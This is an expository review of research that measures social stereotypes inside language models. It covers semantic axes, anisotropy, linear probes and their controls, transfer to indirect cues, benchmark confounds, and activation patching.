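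Language models produce mixed stereotypes, such as warm but less competent, that a single scale from good to bad would hide. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) compares six recent models' ratings of people across 34 regional identities. In all six, regions that scored higher on warmth tended to score lower on competence. The correlation was −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only −0.16 (not significant) for GPT-5.4. These ratings are the models' answers and don't show how the activations are arranged.

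Wu, Li and Xue, in *SCoUT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, connected answers with activations for 98 groups, including doctors, criminals and poor white people. They repeatedly prompted a model to say which of two groups was warmer, or more competent, and varied the order of the two. They then fitted a model of comparative judgement that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It gives each group i a hidden value uᵢ and an amount of noise σᵢ, and predicts how often group i wins against group j:

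P(i beats j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ uses the normal curve to convert a number of standard deviations into a probability. If doctors had a value of 1.5 and lawyers 0.5, each with noise with a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose doctors about 76% of the time.

Comparisons separate groups better than direct ratings, which gave more than a third of the groups the same warmth score. The values fitted to Llama 3.1 70B's choices predicted about 95% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting. In Llama 3.3 70B, the groups fell into four clusters much like those of the theory. Doctors and teachers were high on both warmth and competence, CEOs and lawyers were competent but cold, housekeepers and southerners were warm but less competent, and criminals and goths were low on both.

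Wu and colleagues then recorded the output of each attention head for a short prompt naming a group, and fitted a regression to predict the group's value from it. Predictions from the best heads, in the upper-middle layers, ranked the groups in much the same order as the fitted values, with correlations of 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. Picking the best of several thousand heads tends to inflate the correlations, but the top 1% still averaged 0.73 and 0.79. Because the regression's target came from the model's own choices, the result shows that the model's activations agree with its answers, but not that people see the 98 groups in the same way.

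In a further test, the researchers applied the same regressions to words that people had rated for warmth or competence. The warmth heads separated high-rated from low-rated words about as well as they had separated groups (a gap of 0.081 for words and 0.087 for groups). The competence heads did much worse on words than on groups (0.038 against 0.125). They may be responding partly to the status of a group's occupation or class, which would fit the researchers' suggestion that people also infer a group's competence from its status. If so, a low competence reading could largely reflect a group's lower status.

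Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, built axes for warmth and competence from word lists that psychologists had compiled. They put 100 women's names and 100 men's names into sentences such as "This is Mary" and averaged the activations over all layers. Women's names came out warmer in all twelve models, and men's names came out more competent in ten. Because the researchers solved for warmth and competence together, as in the second calculation for the made-up names, the competence result describes the names' positions after allowing for warmth. Projecting onto each axis separately could give a different result if the axes overlap.

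The results for names also did not fully hold for words such as "mother" and "uncle". In the four Llama 3 models, the female and male words differed significantly only in warmth. With nine words for each gender, the study could easily have missed a difference in competence. Names also carry associations with age, class and ethnicity, so names and these words may not measure the same thing.

### A narrow cone and a few large numbers

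Cosine similarity can be misleading because a large model's activations often lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report an average cosine of 0.99 between random activations in Qwen3-8B. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives averages of 0.69 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.988 for Gemma 3 1B on emotionally neutral sentences. In Gemma 3 1B, a cosine of 0.95 between the activations for a religious group and for "violent" would therefore be lower than the cosine between two typical unrelated sentences, even though it looks alarmingly high.

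A large entry shared by all activations is enough to bring the cosine between any two of them close to 1. If "friend" is at (2, 1) and "thief" is at (1, −2), the two are at right angles and their cosine is 0. If both gain a third entry of 100, their cosine rises to 0.9995.

Subtracting opposite words should remove the shared entry, but small errors remain. If the kind and cruel words happen to differ by 0.5 in the third entry, the average difference is (3, 4, 0.5) instead of (3, 4, 0). "Friend" now scores 11.9 and "thief" 9.0. The gap is still about 3, but both words appear kind. A score of zero on an axis therefore may not be neutral, and a positive score for a group means little without a comparison group.

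Schuster and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-Neo, a small older model. When they classified words with scores above zero as competent and words with scores below zero as incompetent, they were right only 33% of the time, worse than chance. Using the average score as the dividing line raised this to 71%. The problem doesn't affect the correlations with human ratings that Kozlowski and Boutyline report, because adding the same amount to every word's score doesn't change a correlation.

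A large entry that varies from word to word is a bigger problem, because it can change the words' order. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that between one and five "rogue" dimensions dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four older models. With just one of 768 dimensions removed from the last layer of XLNet, one of the four models, cosines computed from the rest explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original cosines. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, and they did not dominate the models' predictions. A similarity score could therefore depend mostly on dimensions that have little to do with meaning or with the model's predictions.

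The problem's severity differs between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no larger than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A high average cosine does not reliably indicate the problem. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions held 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while it took 1,702 directions to hold the same share in XGLM-4.5B, which had an average cosine of 0.90.

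The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosines closer to people's judgements of word similarity. Another remedy is to delete the dominant directions. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), deleting ten of them removed 87% of the advantage that other similarity measures had over cosine, but deleting ten ordinary dimensions did not. These remedies are milder than whitening, which also removes overlaps between axes that carry meaning.

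### Choosing the words, the layer and the sentence

Opposites tend to appear in similar sentences, so their activations can be hard to tell apart. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, tested how well BERT, an older Google model, separates them. They left one adjective out of an axis, rebuilt the axis from the remaining words, and checked whether the missing adjective fell on the correct side. With randomly chosen sentences, 393 axes passed. Standardising the activations and choosing sentences that suited an adjective but not its opposite raised the number to 512. Lower-class–upper-class was among the axes that BERT separated poorly.

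Even a consistent axis reflects associations of any kind. In the same study, health occupations lay near words such as "unhealthy" and "asthmatic" because doctors work among sick people.

*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) points out that subtracting one end of an axis from the other assumes that both are equally informative. This is doubtful for race, since American writers often don't mention a person's race when the person is white. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) reduces the noise from badly chosen words by combining the words that define an axis with human ratings. This may improve the axis, but agreement with the same ratings is then no longer independent evidence.

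There is no agreed way to choose a layer. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that this is a basic obstacle to using activations as scientific measurements, because layers differ in how they mix meaning with grammar and surface features. The gender differences that Schuster and colleagues measured mostly kept the same direction through the network, but in some cases they reversed in the first and last layers. The source of the sentences around the words (Reddit, dictionaries or another model) made little difference to the accuracy of the axes in Llama-3-8B, but a large difference in Gemma-2B.

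Research on emotions gives an idea of how large such effects can be. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared how models arrange 21 emotions. When the procedure was the same, the arrangements in five model families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. But when Jeong compared activations from reading about an emotion with activations from writing about it, the correlation was 0.09 within Mistral 7B and 0.36 within Llama 3.1 8B. Two studies of the same group could therefore disagree because they used different prompts, even if they used the same model.

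### Agreement with average ratings

The correlations with the American survey are good evidence that these axes capture something people would recognise as softness or beauty, but weaker evidence about social groups. The survey's 360 words came from the 1958 study of college students' ratings and include "army", "tornado" and "puppies". An axis that orders such words correctly may still misplace Muslims or nurses, just as word vectors matched Joseph and Morgan's survey better on gender than on race.

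The survey also cannot show whose ratings a model has learned. Each rating is an average, which hides any disagreement among the raters. The embedding study left out some scales, including liberal–conservative, because the answers varied too much for a reliable average, but different populations would be easiest to tell apart on those scales. Psychologists have also found the three main dimensions of such ratings in many countries, so a model trained on almost any population's writing might reproduce them.

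If two populations rate most of the 360 words alike but disagree about a few that name social groups, a model that had learned either population's view of those few words would have almost the same overall correlation with the survey. A high correlation with the survey average therefore doesn't show which population's view the model learned.

Models that agree with people on fixed scales can still differ from them in what they associate with social groups. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people and models wrote down their associations with social groups. People's associations were varied and overlapped between groups, while those of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model formed tighter clusters in other regions of the space of meanings.

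Even the human ratings may not be the raters' own opinions. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) asked raters how warm or competent other people would find a message's writer. Research on the stereotype content model commonly phrases questions this way to reduce the pressure to give socially acceptable answers. Agreement with such ratings would show that a model matches what people think others believe. To find out whose views it matches, researchers need separate ratings from each population on questions where the populations disagree.

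## Classifiers trained to read group information from activations

Unlike a semantic axis, which researchers build from pairs of opposite words, a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. The researcher gives the model texts whose group is already known, such as statements by men and by women, and trains the probe to tell their activations apart, without changing the model. Probes for gender or race often score above 95%, but they can score that high for several reasons other than the model representing the group.

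### Training a probe

A study usually starts with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts, for example 1 for "I'm a woman" and 0 for "I'm a man". The model processes each prompt, and the researcher records the activations at one layer. Many studies take them at the last token, because in a model that works from left to right only that token can carry information from the whole prompt. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to most of the prompts. It learns one weight for each entry in the activation and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

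P(woman | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights, because each activation has thousands of entries and the probe can easily fit chance patterns. The researcher tests the probe on prompts left out of training and repeats the procedure at every layer. Choosing the best of 40 layers by test score slightly inflates that score, so careful researchers choose the layer on one part of the data and test on another.

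The weights w are a direction in activation space. In the made-up activations from the start, "nurse" was (5, 12), "carpenter" was (12, 5) and "woman" was (3, 4). If the probe has learned w = (−0.5, 0.5) and b = 0, "nurse" gets a weighted sum of 3.5 and a probability of 0.97, "carpenter" gets a probability of 0.03, and "woman" gets only 0.62. The output is a sensible probability only for prompts like those in the training set. For other text, it gives a position along the direction, so 0.97 for "nurse" doesn't mean that 97% of nurses are women, or that the model's training text presents them that way.

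Many studies report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen example from one group a higher score than a randomly chosen example from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), an early study of writing by real people, tried to recover writers' gender from the activations of two older model families, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as they processed product reviews and posts on Facebook, Reddit and a fitness site. For the reviews, it also tried to recover age. The probe was a small two-layer network rather than a linear one. With the larger RoBERTa model, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 80.7% for the gender of public figures on Facebook but only 57.3% for members of Congress, whose posts are more formal. Scores rose with the amount of text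 a model had trained on and were still rising at 30 billion words. The best DeBERTa models were clearly better than RoBERTa at judging grammar but no better on writers' gender.

Inferring social groups from real people's writing is still hard, even with newer models. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reported in 2026 that, on conversations between people and chatbots, linear probes on Gemma and Llama models beat simple guesses only in some later layers. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess the users' groups. Its F1 score for gender was 58.6%, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common group, and for age it did slightly worse than that baseline. The near-perfect scores in other studies mostly come from prompts that state the group.

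### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the prompts and train the probe again. Shuffling removes any real relation between activations and labels, so accuracy on new prompts should fall to about 50% for two groups of equal size. Higher accuracy often means only that one group is larger than the other.

A probe may have memorised particular words, which shuffling doesn't reveal. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder test, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. In a study of first names, Mary and David might both be in group A and Susan in group B. Because the groups are random, a probe can sort these names in new sentences only by remembering each name's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's score on the true labels minus its score on the random ones.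 A probe that scores 0.90 on the true labels and 0.62 on the random ones has a selectivity of 0.28. If it scored 0.90 on both, it could have reached its score on the true labels through memorisation alone.

Control tasks and shuffled-label controls are easy to confuse. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which could mean either. The difference matters because shuffling can give the same word different labels in different prompts. Memorising those labels doesn't help on new prompts, so even a probe that memorises well scores at chance.

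Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random-label task looks nothing like natural language and that the best model for it would only memorise. A low score on it may therefore show only that the probe is weak. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how short a code can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. If the activations encode the label clearly, a probe predicts well after few examples and the code is short. Lauscher and colleagues used this measure alongside the F1 score and found the same trends with both. Another, simpler precaution for social groups is to test the probe on names or jobs that were absent from its training data.

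Even a probe that has memorised nothing may detect only what is obvious from the wording. If the prompt contains "I'm a woman", a probe can identify the user's gender from any activation that preserves the word "woman". Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on the text alone. Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for a well-known 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. That study had read users' age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations.

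Language models had written those conversations while playing users of a given age or gender, and the text contained many clues to the user's group. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the clues it had learned were GPT-3.5's writing habits rather than signs of the user's age or gender.

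To put such results on a common scale, Garg calculates what share of the available room above the text classifier a probe covers:

U = (probe − text classifier) / (best possible score − text classifier)

In a study of whether models represent truth, probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where a text classifier scored 0.49. If the best possible score is 1, U is 0.48 / 0.51, or 0.94. For the gender of Llama-2-Chat's users, the text classifier already scored 0.92, so a probe score of 0.94 does almost nothing to prove that the model represents its user's gender. As Garg points out, it doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of its user either. To find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the group.

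The truth probes did well on a kind of statement they had never seen. This kind of transfer is the most useful control for research on social groups. If a probe trained on "I'm a woman" also works on "my name is Susan", it can't depend on the word "woman". A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because two cues for the same group can also differ in meaning. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes probes for race trained either on direct labels or on mentions of languages and countries. The two kinds of probe relied on neurons that only partly overlapped. The neurons found with direct labels were associated with words such as "Asian" and "black", and those found with indirect cues were associated with places such as Haiti and Nigeria. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that models' answers also vary with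 the cue, so a study that uses only names may reach a different conclusion from one that uses only stated identities.

### From stated groups to names, jobs and tastes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) make the most extensive use of transfer in this field, in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They trained probes on prompts in which users state their gender, race and class, then applied the same probes to prompts in which users mention only a name, a job or a taste. They studied four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States.

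The researchers wrote 2,500 prompts in which every combination of male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor appeared equally often, so that a probe for gender could not succeed by detecting race. Each prompt also mentioned someone else with different attributes, as in "I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". Another 500 prompts were ordinary questions that revealed nothing about the user. A quarter of all the prompts were in ten languages other than English. For each layer and attribute, they fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the last token.

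The probes worked best in the middle or upper layers of each network, such as layer 20 of 40 in Magistral and layer 33 of 40 in Qwen. The AUC on held-out prompts at those layers was 0.990 or higher in the three larger models and 0.921 in OLMo. The probes also worked when users implied their gender with a phrase such as "as a father", and they kept working through five or more further turns of conversation. A nonlinear probe did no better on OLMo.

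Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report neither a random-label task nor a text classifier. Mentioning the neighbour prevents a classifier from succeeding by detecting the word "rich" alone, but one that uses pairs of words could still detect "I'm poor". The scores on stated attributes are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The later tests are stronger, because a word-count classifier trained on these statements would have no basis for classifying a user called Jamal or a user who works as a plumber.

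The researchers took 50 common first names for each gender and 50 common surnames each for Black and White Americans from census records, and put each name into 25 prompts. In Magistral, the probes separated first names by gender with an AUC of 0.989 and surnames by race with an AUC of 0.984. Results were similar in the other models.

They did the same with 50 occupations and compared the readings with American labour statistics. The rank correlation between the gender reading and the share of women in each job was 0.79 in Magistral, 0.82 in GPT-OSS and 0.87 in Qwen. The class reading followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.43, 0.70 and 0.40 respectively. A rank correlation compares only the order of the jobs, so a model could place every job too far towards "female" and still score 1. These results are therefore compatible with the finding by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak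 that a model's stories contained more women than the workforce did.

For tastes and possessions, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti returned to the 59 items that 398 Americans had rated for Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans. They wrote ten prompts for each item, such as one in which a user enjoys a steak, and checked whether the probe put pairs of items in the same order as the survey participants had. GPT-OSS placed beer, hamburgers and steak nearer the male end than cheesecake, pastry and salad, and among jobs it placed "nurse" nearest the female end. Guessing would get half the pairs right. For occupations, the percentages of matching pairs were:

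| Scale | Magistral | Qwen | GPT-OSS | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9 | 95.7 | 85.1 | 68.1 |
| Race | 58.1 | 58.1 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Class | 58.7 | 69.6 | 78.3 | 71.7 |

Agreement was generally good for gender and uneven for race and class, much as it had been for word vectors. In GPT-OSS, the orderings of clothes and music by class were barely better than chance. The test left out pairs whose ratings from participants did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which removed the hardest comparisons.

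OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check the model's readings against it. They searched a random sample of ten billion tokens for occupations and sports and took a thousand snippets for each. GPT-5 labelled the person doing the job or sport as a man, a woman or unclear, based on pronouns, titles and names. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on 250 snippets. The share of women in the snippets correlated with OLMo's gender reading at 0.80 for occupations and 0.78 for sports. For the other three models, they used a sample of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many companies train on, and again found that the readings matched the text.

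### Benchmarks that agree with one another

The readings correlate with the workforce data, the survey and the training text. These three benchmarks also correlate with one another, so a high correlation with one of them doesn't establish whether the model has learned the facts, what the public believes, or what writers wrote.

People know roughly what proportion of workers in different jobs are women. *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compared 281 respondents' estimates of the proportion of women in various roles with real proportions, mostly from British government statistics. The correlation was 0.85 for the 205 roles with reliable figures. Gender associations in text also reflect the workforce, though less closely. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), the gender associations of 62 occupations in word vectors correlated at 0.57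 with British employment figures. In the research by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, American ratings of occupations predicted word vectors better than census figures did.

Suppose a model has learned only the true share of women in each job, and has learned it imperfectly, so its readings correlate with the workforce figures at 0.82. If people's estimates correlate with those figures at 0.85, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the readings will correlate with the estimates at 0.82 × 0.85, or about 0.70. A researcher who had only the survey estimates could take that correlation as proof that the model had absorbed public opinion. Similarly, someone who had only the workforce figures could conclude that a model had learned the true shares when it had learned only the public's estimates.

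A match with American figures doesn't show that the associations are American either. *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (2020) compares US labour statistics with those of countries such as Denmark, Sweden and Russia, and finds that the gender balance of jobs correlates strongly across them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that Qwen and Magistral picked up American stereotypes from English text. That is plausible, but Chinese and French text about nurses and plumbers might have led to nearly the same order.

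It makes sense for the benchmarks to agree, because writers describe the workforce and readers learn about jobs from what they read. Beliefs also influence the workforce. *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios* presents the argument that children absorb stereotypes early and later choose careers that fit them. In *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016) therefore warn that the high correlation they found does not prove that people's beliefs come from the real proportions.

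Telling the benchmarks apart requires jobs on which they disagree, and such jobs are scarce. Garnham and colleagues found only seven roles for which people's estimates were off by more than 50 percentage points, including butlers, archivists and barbers, and in all seven people overestimated the share of men. The official figures were reliable for only one of these roles, barbers, which is too few for a test. A model that placed barbers firmly at the male end would be reflecting common belief, or text that expresses it, rather than the British workforce.

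The text benchmark also depends on what researchers count. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested the idea that people mention gender when it is surprising, just as they mention a banana's colour only when it isn't yellow. They searched Reddit threads and the English Wikipedia for 37 occupations preceded by adjectives such as "male" and "female". How surprising a gender was barely correlated with how often it was mentioned (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). Reddit users specified both "male" and "female" more often for jobs with more women (correlations of 0.42 and 0.50). Counting phrases such as "male nurse" would therefore give a different benchmark from counting pronouns, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti partly did.

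Of the three comparisons, the one with OLMo's training text comes closest to explaining the readings, because OLMo could learn facts and opinions about jobs only from text. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give workforce correlations only for the other three models, so we can't tell whether OLMo's readings match its training text more closely than they match the workforce. OLMo's readings agreed least with the survey on the gender of jobs. This could be because OLMo learned the peculiarities of its text, but it is also by far the smallest of the four models and may simply be less accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the link between text and readings as a correlation and leave its cause to future work.

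### Stereotyped tastes and stated identities

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested one cue at a time. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied what happens when cues accumulate over a conversation and when they contradict what the user has said. They built 14,000 conversations from templates for 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race or social class. Each opened with an introduction that either stated the user's group or did not reveal it. The user then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian people. The researchers took most of these associations from social science articles.

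They trained probes only on the introductions, with an extra label for "no information". Before each reading, they added the start of a sentence about which group the model thinks the user belongs to (for example, which race). On the introductions, the probes reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers in all three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B).

When users had not stated their race, the probe for Gemma classified them as "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations, but in 98.8% of conversations full of stereotypically Asian items by the end. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when users asked directly about their own race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The stereotype sometimes appeared in responses to indirect requests. After a conversation with Asian items, a user asked Llama for a story about a festival from their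 culture, and the story included Korean street food and K-pop.

A stated identity reduced the effect but did not always prevent it. For white users and non-binary users whose interests were stereotypical of another group, the probe for Gemma predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The probe for Llama mostly matched the stated identity, but it predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

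These percentages count how often the probe chose a label, not how strongly the activations supported it, and a probe has to choose a label even for activations unlike any in its training. In neutral conversations, the probes for Gemma and Llama tended to drift towards "child" as the user's age, although nothing in the text suggested a child. The probe behind the 98.8% figure may also be responding to Asia as a topic rather than to the user's identity, because it learned "Asian" from introductions in which the only mention of Asia was the user's identity. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti guarded against this by including a neighbour with different attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to each group's name as the next word in the unfinished sentence. Stereotyped items shifted this measure too, which supports the stronger interpretation because the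 measure doesn't rely on a probe.

### A nationality named in the prompt

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) uses more controls than most studies, but it shows how a control can fail to test what it is meant to test. The researchers had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles in the role of a British or a Chinese academic or student. They averaged the activations over the words the model wrote, leaving out the prompt, and trained a probe to tell the two nationalities apart. At layer 18, the probe reached 96.8% accuracy in cross-validation and classified all 54 held-out texts correctly.

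With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy was 49.9%. A classifier trained on the words of the finished texts reached 37.1%. The researchers also trained the probe on one of their three families of prompts and tested it on another. Accuracy was above 84% in five of the six pairings and 58.9% in the sixth. They conclude that the model's encoding of nationality goes beyond prompt wording and vocabulary, and that readers cannot see it in the finished text.

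But every prompt named the nationality. Gemma's attention heads can carry information from the prompt to each word it writes, so the activations may simply preserve the instruction to write as a British or a Chinese person. The text classifier never saw the prompts, and could have scored 100% if it had, by looking for the word "British". The transfer between families has the same weakness, because the prompts in every family named the nationality.

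The text classifier scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of the matched design. Each topic has three British and three Chinese texts. When one of the British texts is in the test set, the training set contains at most two British texts on that topic but up to three Chinese ones, so a classifier that relies on topic will tend to guess wrong. Putting all the texts on a topic in either the training set or the test set would have made the comparison fairer.

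Jackson and colleagues found differences in style at the words where the probe's signal was strongest. For example, hedges such as "perhaps" made up 3.4% of these words in the British texts and 2.3% in the Chinese ones. Across whole texts, they found no significant differences in grammar or tone. The study is good evidence that Gemma's activations track the role it is playing, but weak evidence that they represent British and Chinese academics as writing differently.

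### Telling groups apart and linking them with traits

A probe that separates Black from White surnames shows that the model's activations encode which group a name suggests. This information is part of understanding English, and a model needs similar information about gender to choose the right pronoun. The probe does not show whether the model links either group with crime, warmth or skill. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats recognising a group and showing bias about it as separate mechanisms, and examines whether researchers can remove one without the other.

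When a gender probe responds to "I'm a nurse", it does reveal an association between a job and a gender, but the association runs from the job to the gender. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 working women, 1,000 working men and 40 nurses, 36 of them women, 90% of nurses are women, but only 3.6% of working women are nurses. A model that guesses the gender of nurses well may have learned only the first fact. To support the claim that the model represents women as suited to nursing, a test would have to start from the group and measure the trait.

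Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether a model's internal representation of a user's expertise varies with the user's social group. To find a direction for expertise, they averaged the model's activations for statements by experts, such as one about having studied a topic for years, and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. They then took 2,000 questions about 20 professions, added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far the activation lay along that direction. The statements used to define the direction don't mention any group, so a difference between groups can't simply mean that the model tells them apart.

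The direction passed some basic checks in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Adults scored higher than children, and people with a relevant job usually scored higher than people with an unrelated one. In Gemma-2-2B, White and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users, while in Gemma-2-9B, Black, Hispanic and low-income users had high scores. The differences between social groups did not follow a familiar stereotype. Fuentes and Mueller call such differences implicit biases, but they note beside their main chart that they saw no significant differences by gender or race. Stating a profession generally narrowed the gaps in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

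In their hiring experiment, candidates whom the Gemma models accepted scored higher on expertise than those they rejected, as one would expect, but in Llama-3-8B the rejected candidates often scored higher. A direction that represents expertise when someone asks a question may therefore represent something else when the model reads a CV. Researchers can determine whether a model uses such a direction at all only by changing the activations.

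## Interventions that test whether a model uses what can be read

A probe can detect information that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose one entry of a model's activations is 1 for women's names and −1 for men's, and every later layer multiplies this entry by zero. A probe would identify gender perfectly, but changing the entry would not change the model's output. Information can also stay in the residual stream after the model last uses it, because layers only add to the stream.

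To test whether a model uses the information that can be read from its activations, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Activation patching swaps in activations from another text, ablation removes neurons or features, and steering shifts the activations along a direction.

### Giving a nurse the activations of a man

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to gender stereotypes in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The approach comes from research on indirect causes. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may affect the disease too. In the model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, a neuron or attention head to the aspirin, and the next word to the patient's health.

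After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, y:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure how much of this passes through one neuron, the researchers left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has when the model reads "man":

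indirect effect = y(nurse, with the neuron's value from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

Swapping a neuron's value in this way is called activation patching. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1, meaning that changing this neuron alone had doubled the odds of "he" against "she".

Across 2,873 prompts about 169 professions, the neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer. An untrained copy of GPT-2 showed almost no total effect, so the effect comes from training. In the trained models, the size of the total effect correlated only moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession was. Because "man" is male by definition, this test shows where any kind of gender information passes from a noun to a pronoun, so it does not isolate the stereotype about nurses.

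The researchers' test of attention heads comes closer to testing the stereotype. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" if she is the farmer. The researchers replaced each head's attention with its attention on the same sentence with "he". In the small version of GPT-2, ten of the 144 heads had as large an effect as all 144 together, partly because many of the others had little effect or the opposite effect.

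### Where a stereotype is readable and where it has influence

Patching every part of a large model separately takes a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates the results from a gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each entry of the activations. It needs a "clean" prompt that should lead to the right answer and a "corrupted" one that should lead to the stereotyped answer. For layer ℓ, the estimate is:

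effect(ℓ) ≈ g(ℓ) · (a_clean(ℓ) − a_corrupted(ℓ))

Here the a's are the activations from the two prompts, and g is the gradient of the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the strongest wrong answer. If g is (2, −1) and the activations differ by (0.5, 0.2), patching should raise the margin by about 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2, or 0.8. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all layers, but the estimate can be inaccurate when the activations differ a lot, because networks are nonlinear.

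*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared these estimates with probes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions were in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish and covered age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text didn't give enough evidence to tell, but Llama chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama answered correctly except in Dutch, where it still chose the grandfather.

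For the probes, the researchers took questions whose text contradicted the stereotype and appended either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. The probes told these answers apart best in the middle layers, where the F1 score peaked at 0.845 in Llama (layer 15 of 32) and at 0.894 and 0.899 in Qwen and Gemma (layers 21 to 23). With shuffled labels, the score stayed near 0.5. Because the stereotyped answer was always wrong in these items, the probes may partly have detected that an answer contradicted the text.

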